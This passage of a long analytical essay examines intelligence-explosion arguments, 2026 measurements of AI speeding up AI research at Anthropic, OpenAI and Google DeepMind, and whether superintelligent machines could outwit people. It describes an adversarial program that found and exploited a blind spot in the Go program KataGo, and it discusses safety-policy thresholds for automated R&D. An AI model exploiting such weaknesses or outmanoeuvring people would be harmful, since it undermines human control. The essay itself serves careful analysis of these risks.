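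A minimum round length would also change the calculation based on Chan and colleagues' figures, in which software becomes infinitely good after about 19 months. Suppose that each doubling in software quality takes one full round and that no round can be shorter than a month. The first six doublings are unaffected and take about 15 months. Later ones take a month each, so in month 19 the software is about 500 times as good as at the start. Progress never exceeds 4.5 times its initial speed, so it never reaches the tenfold speed-up.

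That limit depends on each round bringing one doubling. If each monthly round brought three doublings, progress would be 13.5 times as fast as at the start. So a forecaster needs to know both how long the rounds are and how much each one achieves, which a doubling time combines in a single number. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### From human speed to machine speed

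If generation times fall to a minimum and stay there, Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace.
4. The systems approach a ceiling and progress levels off.

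Suppose each round improves the software by 50%, and automation shortens a round from a year to a month. Annual improvement would rise from 1.5-fold to about 130-fold. An equation with a singularity might describe this acceleration very well and still be wrong about everything afterwards.

The third phase requires each round to keep bringing the same percentage gain. If each round instead added a fixed amount, progress would become linear. Ord finds the exponential version quite plausible but has no data from automated research to support it. As research gets harder, the gains might shrink as quickly as automation shortens the rounds, and the second phase would then barely be noticeable.

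He has a better argument for the minimum itself, which is that the fastest kinds of self-improvement affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning the software around it might find some useful changes but would probably run out of them quickly if the underlying model stayed the same. To improve the model, a company has to go through one of the slower rounds.

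### Infinity on one scale, full marks on another

The same progress can look explosive or steady depending on the scale used to measure it, as with chess ratings. Ord shows that whether progress counts as a singularity depends less on the choice of scale. If a score becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date, so researchers don't have to decide which of the two better measures intelligence.

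Other changes of scale can create a singularity or remove one. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe how long a system works before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by two percentage points every month:

| Month | Tasks it gets right | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
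| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The last column has a singularity in month 5, although the system has only made steady progress towards full marks. Ord compares this with the physics of black holes. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole in which a quantity became infinite at the event horizon, the black hole's outer boundary. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from his coordinates, not from the black hole.

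METR's time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. If it became infinite, the system would never fail at the kinds of task it was tested on, however long they were. It might still lack creativity, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Perfect reliability would not necessarily shorten the next round of research, either. An infinite score on such a test could therefore be real without being evidence of infinite intelligence.

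Measures of efficiency have a similar limitation. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of AI good at every intellectual task, because developers rely heavily on training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

### What a run of data can show

Whether growth has a singularity depends on what happens at every level of *A*, all the way to infinity, which nobody can measure. Returns that are above 1 today may later fall below it, or the reverse. Ord still counts measured returns above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

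Rising growth rates aren't proof of a singularity either. Suppose an AI system improves by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues for a year, the system becomes about 310 times as good. This growth is faster than exponential, but the total improvement stays finite however long the pattern lasts.

Close to the threshold, researchers can't measure AI progress anywhere near accurately enough to tell whether it would lead to a singularity. A *p* of 1.01 leads to one and a *p* of 0.99 doesn't. Yet if the first doubling takes a year in both cases, after five years the software would be about 34 times as good with the higher *p* and about 31 times as good with the lower.

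A long period of ordinary progress wouldn't rule out a singularity. In the most realistic of Moravec's 1999 models, people keep adding to knowledge at a steady pace while computers gradually contribute more. Knowledge grows linearly at first, then looks roughly exponential for a while before it shoots up to infinity.

The 1960 population model that Thorstad mentions shows how a close fit can mislead. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 population estimates covering almost 2,000 years. Its growth exponent was about 2. According to Amanda Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the curve implied that the population's doubling time would fall from about 30 years in 1960 to five years by 2016 and six months by late 2025. The population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. The exact day was a joke, as Alice Gibbs (2026)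 reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

Shendruk finds that the formula worked until the 1990s, while Sandberg puts the break at about 1970. The long-term figures still show growth heading towards infinity. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko uses data up to 2023 and finds a period of such growth beginning around 1700, which points to a singularity in 2030.

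A human population can't double every six months, because pregnancy takes nine. Human generation time would therefore have ended the trend eventually, but the trend ended decades before reaching that limit. Sandberg describes one proposed explanation, that people began having fewer children and investing more in each. Likewise, a minimum generation time prevents AI progress from following such a curve to infinity, but something else could stop it much sooner.

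### Too fast for people

A technological singularity doesn't require a mathematical one. People lose the ability to predict or control events that outpace their understanding and their institutions, and that can happen at a finite speed. Ord gives the example of a tenfold speed-up, in which the curve of progress keeps the same shape but each year brings what would have been a decade of progress. If a government took two years to write a law on AI, the technology would advance as much in that time as it would have in twenty years at the old pace.

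Solomonoff made a similar point. His equations reached infinity, and he took this to show that they would break down. But he considered it very likely that the scientific community, including its machines, could grow at least a hundredfold in 11 years. To illustrate this, he listed the main developments of the previous hundred years, including relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year.

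Solomonoff hoped that intelligent machines could explain new technologies to people and predict their social effects, but he wasn't certain that people would use those predictions wisely. He wrote that people had had many years to consider what to do with nuclear energy and had not done very well.

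## Is AI already speeding up AI research? Measurements from 2026

For decades, AI contributed so little to its own development that nobody could check whether it was speeding that development up. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported on how much it now contributes, and an outside group spent eleven weeks examining the evidence at Anthropic.

Some of their figures measure how quickly a company's models improve, while others measure how much faster its staff work or how much research its agents finish alone. A company can make a large gain on one of these measures and a small gain on another, because faster staff still have to wait for experiments.

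### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models. The team did not try the unreleased models itself.

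METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That would mean Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in two.

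The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

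The 1.9 figure also depends on the choice of baseline. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a time before late 2025, which makes its later pace look faster. If its earlier pace was 20% below what it could normally have sustained, the figure drops to about 1.5.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. The company's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

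Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and said the material it removed was confidential and could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

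Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding also depends on evidence that readers can't see.

Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2. The company said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

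The factor of 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company reaches it if progress is at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

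### Other explanations for the faster pace

A single very good model can look like a change in the pace of progress. Anthropic's released models alone are consistent with Claude Mythos being a large one-time advance and the pace being otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule out this explanation. An earlier Anthropic estimate put the acceleration at about 1.7, and the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR added the most recent internal models.

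The data also fit a mixture of the two. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump can come from one good idea or one unusually large training run, so only the steeper trend would be a sign that research itself had become faster. On this reading, the lasting acceleration is real but smaller than METR's central estimate.

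A more serious objection is that Anthropic may simply have made the same advance as OpenAI a year later. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024. In mid-to-late 2024, the best models began improving about twice as fast on the ordinary Epoch index, as developers began to train reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. Almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models didn't begin improving faster until late 2025, when their rate rose by about the same amount.

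Each company has sped up only once, by a factor of about two. If AI assistance had doubled the pace a second time, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Nobody credits AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

This explanation is partly compatible with METR's, since METR also thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. They disagree about what has kept the pace high since then, which METR thinks was mostly AI. But OpenAI's progress stayed at its faster pace after 2024, when its agents could do much less, so the new training method may be able to sustain a doubled pace without much help from AI. On the public evidence, nostalgebraist's explanation is about as good as METR's. METR may have had good reasons for rejecting it, but they would be in the redacted material.

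### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

If METR is right, Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra estimates the speedup at about tenfold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

1. **Software has to improve more than twice as fast.** Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better software. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and training compute still contributes one, software must contribute three. It has to improve three times as fast. If software had contributed two-thirds of the earlier progress, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because both the size of the acceleration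 and AI's share of it are uncertain.

2. **Labour has to rise by more than that.** Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter equally, using a common economic formula (the Cobb-Douglas model):

 speed of software progress = √(labour × compute for experiments)

 If compute grows as it did before, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

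3. **The extra labour has to keep growing.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset the rising difficulty. Staff numbers are still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the faster pace. After several months, Cotra thinks the gain may need to be about tenfold.

Cotra stresses that this is like each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is different from each having the output of a team of ten, since ten people get in one another's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring, however many people it added.

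The arithmetic is sound, but small changes to the inputs change the result a lot. Suppose that software and compute used to contribute equally and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. The second step then gives a labour gain of about six with METR's main estimate of 1.9, but only about 2.7 with the estimate of 1.4. If nostalgebraist is right that AI had little to do with the acceleration, the calculation gives no reason to think that researchers are much faster.

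The required increase in labour could also be larger. If compute accounts for two-thirds of the research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, rather than half, making software progress two to three times as fast would take eight to 27 times as much labour. If labour couldn't replace experiments at all, no amount of it would have been enough, and faster progress would have required more compute for experiments or better use of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but the published findings don't show how much compute went to experiments. If that amount grew unusually fast, less extra labour would be needed to explain the same acceleration.

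Cotra notes that her result of 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. They voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The match adds little support because the inputs to her estimate allow anything from less than 3 to 27.

### What staff and code counts can show

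People find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported that AI tools made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI had multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question. Speed gains are usually larger than gains in value, because people often use AI for work they would otherwise have thought barely worth doing. Participants estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and predicted a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. METR found the answers broadly consistent with one another but gave tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were that large.

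Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Productivity claims also need a clear definition. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict test for the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in April. The claim is true if Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them all and have its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. The author thought a gain that large very unlikely. Cotra uses the same test, and her estimate seven months later is more than twice as high.

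Counts of code are more objective, but nobody knows how much a line of code is worth. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the company's early years. It calls the increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software.

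Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. If each line is as good as one written before 2025, total output more than doubles in every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree.

A simple version of this calculation, using the same kind of formula as Cotra's, assumes that coding has a weight of one-third in a researcher's output and that everything else stays the same. Eight times as much code then doubles output, because 8^(1/3) is 2. If half of the code is padding, useful code has only quadrupled and output rises by about 60%. The result depends heavily on code quality, which the count doesn't measure.

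Anthropic has also reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. In another internal test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Speeding up code is a real research skill, but the task is ideal for AI because a computer can time the result in seconds.

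The figure that comes closest to measuring automation is the share of research work that AI does with only high-level supervision. Anthropic reports that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through those two points would reach 100% around November 2027. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's internal data to a similar date, with Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027. But companies automate the easiest work first, so the last 25% of the work could take much longer to automate than the first 25%.

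### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared two weeks after METR's assessment and is much more detailed. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March.

When success rates rise this much, the time saved can rise by an even larger factor. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the person has to do the whole task anyway. At a 23% success rate, using the agent saves an average of 11 minutes per task. At 46%, double that rate, it saves 53 minutes, almost five times as much.

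The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference (running a trained model for its users). If every project needs both kinds of work, the kind agents do less well will limit the speed of the whole project. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

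Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, which makes the trend harder to interpret. If they have learned which tasks suit an agent, part of the rise from 23% to 46% comes from choosing tasks better. If they now trust agents with harder work, the rise understates how much agents have improved.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users as much as $23,000. Another forum user, Grendel1209 (2026), argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that the results count against METR's conclusion. Since July, researchers' use of coding tools has risen about tenfold, and the amount of code each person changes has also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. If AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, a rival with models nearly as good should show a large gain too.

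The flat number of experiments is good evidence that code no longer limits OpenAI's research. Either a shortage of chips or a move to fewer, larger experiments would produce this pattern. Larger experiments might each be worth more, so the flat number alone doesn't show that research has stalled. At Anthropic, by contrast, one researcher told METR that people used to skip ideas because each took a day or two to build, and that they now try far more of them.

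METR also looked for an acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during its main training run. Its analysis, published on November 24, found that the loss began to fall faster around March 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a third forum user, suggests an explanation that doesn't involve AI research assistants. By this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to make its main training runs larger, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. One of OpenAI's leaders had described the resulting model in much the same way. The writer doesn't claim to have proved this, but anyone who claims that AI caused the improvement should first rule it out.

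Google DeepMind found no acceleration. Decrypt (October 2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment.

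A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). His statement and the company's report can both be true. If research is getting harder, AI can be essential to keeping progress steady without making it any faster. AI's contribution may also have grown in the meantime, or Kavukcuoglu may have described it more generously in an interview than the company had in its report.

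These results could all be correct, since the companies measure different things and Anthropic may be further ahead in using AI for research. Naam points out that outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic, which reports the largest acceleration, has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. He calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

### Longer tasks and weaker judgement

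METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models.

The time horizon of the leading models has doubled about every four months, which is eightfold growth a year. If AI were speeding up research on this measure, the doubling time would get shorter, so rapid growth alone isn't evidence that progress is accelerating.

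*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the results. METR added much longer tasks and some tasks that depend on judgement. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were worse at judgement than at coding. In one test, models designed new ways of evaluating AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

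A likely reason is that developers rely on training problems whose answers a computer can check, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment that Salvaggio cites showed the same weak judgement.

These tests help explain how AI can speed up research without being able to take it over. METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". AI lets people test their ideas sooner, but they still choose what to try. Cotra's tenfold estimate is for people working with AI, so it could be right even if agents have poor judgement of their own.

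This also explains why two writers compare the same year with the *AI 2027* forecast and reach opposite conclusions. Mowshowitz looks at the overall pace of progress at Anthropic and finds that its doubling puts AI several months ahead of the forecast. Naam looks at how much agents inside OpenAI and Google can do reliably without help, and finds that the tasks they complete are about a hundredth as long as the forecast implies. If both are right, the forecast was too low on how much AI would help researchers and much too early on when it would replace them.

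### Does each gain bring the next one sooner?

Cotra says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if Anthropic's acceleration compounds. Better models would make researchers faster still, and the researchers would then produce the next improvement sooner. Mowshowitz extrapolates similarly and estimates less than a year until full recursive self-improvement, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

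A doubled pace over one year doesn't show that the gains compound. Suppose that an index used to rise by 15 points a year and then rises by 30 in a single year. At least three patterns would fit:

| What happened | Total gain after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump of 15 points, then the old pace | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| A lasting change to 30 points a year | 30 | 60 | 90 |
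| A pace that doubles every year | 30 | 90 | 210 |

Good had only the last of these in mind. The unreleased models make it less likely that Anthropic saw only a jump, but the published estimates don't show whether the faster pace is steady or still rising. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 after METR added newer models is consistent with a rising pace, but it is also well within the margin of error.

AI's help could still be growing even if the pace of research held steady at twice its old level. By Cotra's reasoning, research gets harder more quickly when it moves faster, so AI has to contribute more each month just to maintain that pace. A great deal of automation could therefore produce a higher but constant speed if the returns to research effort were too low for the pace to keep rising. The doubling alone doesn't show whether AI has passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

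Many informed people were surprised that the pace had changed at all. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Even if much of the acceleration at Anthropic has other causes, AI is very probably making some parts of AI research faster. To find out whether the gains compound, researchers would need scores for several more generations of models and the dates when a company's own staff began using each one. They could then see whether each model shortened the wait for the next improvement. METR used both kinds of data in its assessment, so Anthropic already keeps these records.

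## Would such machines outsmart people?

Faster AI research would matter much less if the machines it produced were never much cleverer than the people who built them. Good concluded that the machines would leave human intelligence far behind, or in everyday terms, outsmart people. Outsmarting people includes both solving problems they can't solve and beating them when each side wants something different and tries to anticipate the other's plans.

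A machine could be better than people at solving problems without being able to outwit them. It might prove theorems that no mathematician could and still lose a negotiation. Success in a contest depends on the opponent's skill rather than on a fixed level of difficulty, so the winner can be far from perfect. For example, a fraudster only has to understand the victim slightly better than the victim understands the fraud.

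"Can't solve" here means can't in practice. With unlimited time and paper, a person could work through every step of any computer program by hand.

### Many minds and better minds

Bostrom describes three kinds of superintelligence. The first is a mind that is simply faster. The second, a collective superintelligence, consists of many smaller intellects. In his definition, quoted on the EA Forum, its performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". The third, a quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5* compares the three to the ways a baker can improve, which are to bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones.

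Collective intelligence suits work that people can divide up. Quality of intelligence matters most for problems that no number of ordinary minds would solve. Bostrom expects each kind to be able to create the other eventually, since a large enough team of human-level machines might design a better machine. That step depends on all the assumptions behind the explosion argument, including that the difficulty of research doesn't grow faster than the team.

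A machine as capable as one person would be far less capable than a civilisation. No one person can design a modern chip, build the factory and run the power station. Humanity does these things with billions of specialists and their libraries, tools and institutions. A single copy of a human-level machine would add about as much as one more capable person.

Large numbers of machines could change this quickly. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million artificial researchers at one company is about twice the number of full-time researchers in the world, which UNESCO put at just under nine million in 2018. But more researchers don't always make proportionately more progress. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of significant advances to measure progress per scientist, and found that it fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of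 scientists grew by about the same factor, which would mean the overall rate of progress hardly changed.

The commenter blames the way science is organised, because scientists can't absorb most of what other scientists produce. Others in the discussion reply that earlier generations made the easy discoveries, and a graphene researcher says each of his own experiments had to be much harder than the last. We can't tell from the lists of advances which explanation is right. Copies of a model could read far more of one another's work than people can, which would help with the first problem but not the second.

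Bostrom also argues that the quality of individual minds matters. Isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have language, fire and complex tools, which no other ape has, without belonging to a civilisation of millions. Chollet's point about culture still applies, since even a small band inherits the knowledge of many generations. But chimpanzees raised among people don't acquire that knowledge, so culture can't explain the whole difference.

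### Room above the human brain

The human brain has to fit through the birth canal, run on about 20 watts and send its signals along slow nerve fibres. A data centre has none of these restrictions. *Superintelligence 5* also lists advantages in software. Engineers could edit a digital mind without damaging it, copy it, and in some designs let the copies share memories.

Engineers could give such a machine specialised systems for subjects that people reason through slowly. A person recognises a friend's face instantly, because much of the brain is devoted to vision, but may need days to find a fault in a long program. A machine with an equally powerful system for computer code might notice the fault at a glance.

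Evolution provides another reason to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and use the same basic components, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Bostrom suggests that we are probably the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation, because our ancestors started one as soon as they were able to. That level of intelligence is very unlikely to also be the highest possible.

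Walsh accepts that there is no reason to think people are at the limit of intelligence, but sees no more reason to think the limit is far above us. Complex systems can have limits that nobody would guess from their parts. His example is Dunbar's number, which puts the limit on the stable relationships a person can maintain at between 100 and 250.

The example of Dunbar's number supports the other side, because the number comes from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates, so the limit rises as brains get bigger. The argument from evolution makes it likely that much better minds are possible, but Walsh is right that it doesn't show how much better. They could be twice as good as ours at research or a thousand times as good.

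### Winning without a single scale

Riemer and Peter objected that intelligence isn't a single scale on which machines overtake people, and many philosophers share their doubt. *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites several who question whether general intelligence is a coherent idea, but notes that the case for a singularity might be restated without it. Ord observes that even people who accept that intelligence is real disagree about what it is. Chollet, for example, defines it as efficiency in learning new skills. By that definition, a model that needed a library's worth of text to learn what a child learns in a few years would rate poorly, however well it performed.

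A machine doesn't need a position on a single scale to beat people at many tasks. Consider a person and two imaginary machines with these scores:

| Task | Person | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| Planning | 50 | 80 | 95 |
| Judging people | 50 | 60 | 20 |

Machine A does better than the person at every task, so it comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted, and nobody has to decide what intelligence is. Machine B's score depends on the weights. It averages 71 if the tasks count equally, but only about 35 if judging people counts for 80% and the other two tasks for 10% each.

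In a contest, how much each ability counts depends on who sets the terms. Machine B wins easily if it can settle the matter with software, but loses if its opponents can make everything depend on judging people. So the objection doesn't show that machines could never outsmart people, but it does show that a machine far ahead of us at most things could lose through one weakness.

### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

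Go shows how quickly a machine can pass human ability. In 2017 DeepMind gave its program AlphaGo Zero the rules of the game but no human games to learn from. The program started with random moves and improved by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its progress showed no sign of stopping naturally at the human level.

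Unlike most human activities, Go is ideal for this method because the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a program can play millions of games and determine the winner of each with certainty.

A few years later, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, another superhuman Go program. Their program lost to human amateurs but beat KataGo almost every time. It let KataGo form a ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late. In early 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method and used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Retraining protected KataGo against the original attack, but attackers found new versions.

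A decent human player would have noticed the surrounded ring. KataGo would beat any person in a normal game of Go, but it lost to an amateur who knew where it was weak.

The flaw in KataGo offers only slight reassurance to anyone who expects to face a superhuman machine. People had played KataGo for years without finding the flaw. Another program found it, with unlimited practice against a copy of KataGo that never changed. People facing a new machine in a real conflict might not have the chance to practice against it first.

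### Mathematics in 2026

The best evidence that machines can solve problems people can't comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the speed of a smooth flow could become infinite in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize problems to be solved. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*. If they all ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, equivalent to one agent running for about 100 years.

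That achievement was as much collective as individual, and people may have been close to it themselves. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a dispute over unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Two of them, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, were working on related problems with help from several AI models. OpenAI denies Buckmaster's account of how its effort began.

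The unit distance conjecture is a cleaner example. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the largest possible number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart on a flat surface grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Seven months earlier, an OpenAI executive had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's problems, but the mathematician Thomas Bloom showed that it had only found published solutions. The website Live in the Future (2026) reports that this time Bloom signed the paper in which outside mathematicians endorsed the result.

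In October, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three has to be in its named position. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed that, although some methods are faster than trying every setting, the time needed grows exponentially with any method.

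Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal model found the core of the new method with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Chan and colleagues equate a researcher's working day with half a million tokens, which would make this 28 days of work. Specialists had known about the question for 27 years. The token count may leave out failed attempts, and the model had learned from the specialists' papers. But an ordinarily competent researcher would not have found the method in 28 days, so the result seems to reflect the quality of the model's thinking and not just the amount.

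Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, gives another example. It concerns the fewest colours needed to paint every point of a flat surface so that no two points one unit apart match. For nearly seventy years mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four with an arrangement of 1,581 points. OpenAI's model later ruled out five by proving that any painting with five colours would imply a mathematically better-behaved one, and that no five-colour painting of that kind exists. Researchers had studied well-behaved paintings before, but the link between them and all other paintings was new. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, Gasarch (2026) assumed that the model had searched for a bigger arrangement than de Grey's.

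The computer scientist Henry Yuen had a similar experience with a problem about games between players who share quantum entanglement. He had proved part of the result in 2016 and left the rest open. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that OpenAI's proof starts where his paper stopped and gets past the limits of his approach. A month earlier, he had tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem with little success.

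These machines still fail at most of what they try. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the 372 open problems solved in OpenAI's October release were less than 10% of those the company had given its model. The machines also sometimes stop too soon. When an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, it tried 650 ideas and none worked. According to Anthropic, after he told it to try again, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, though not a proof of the hypothesis.

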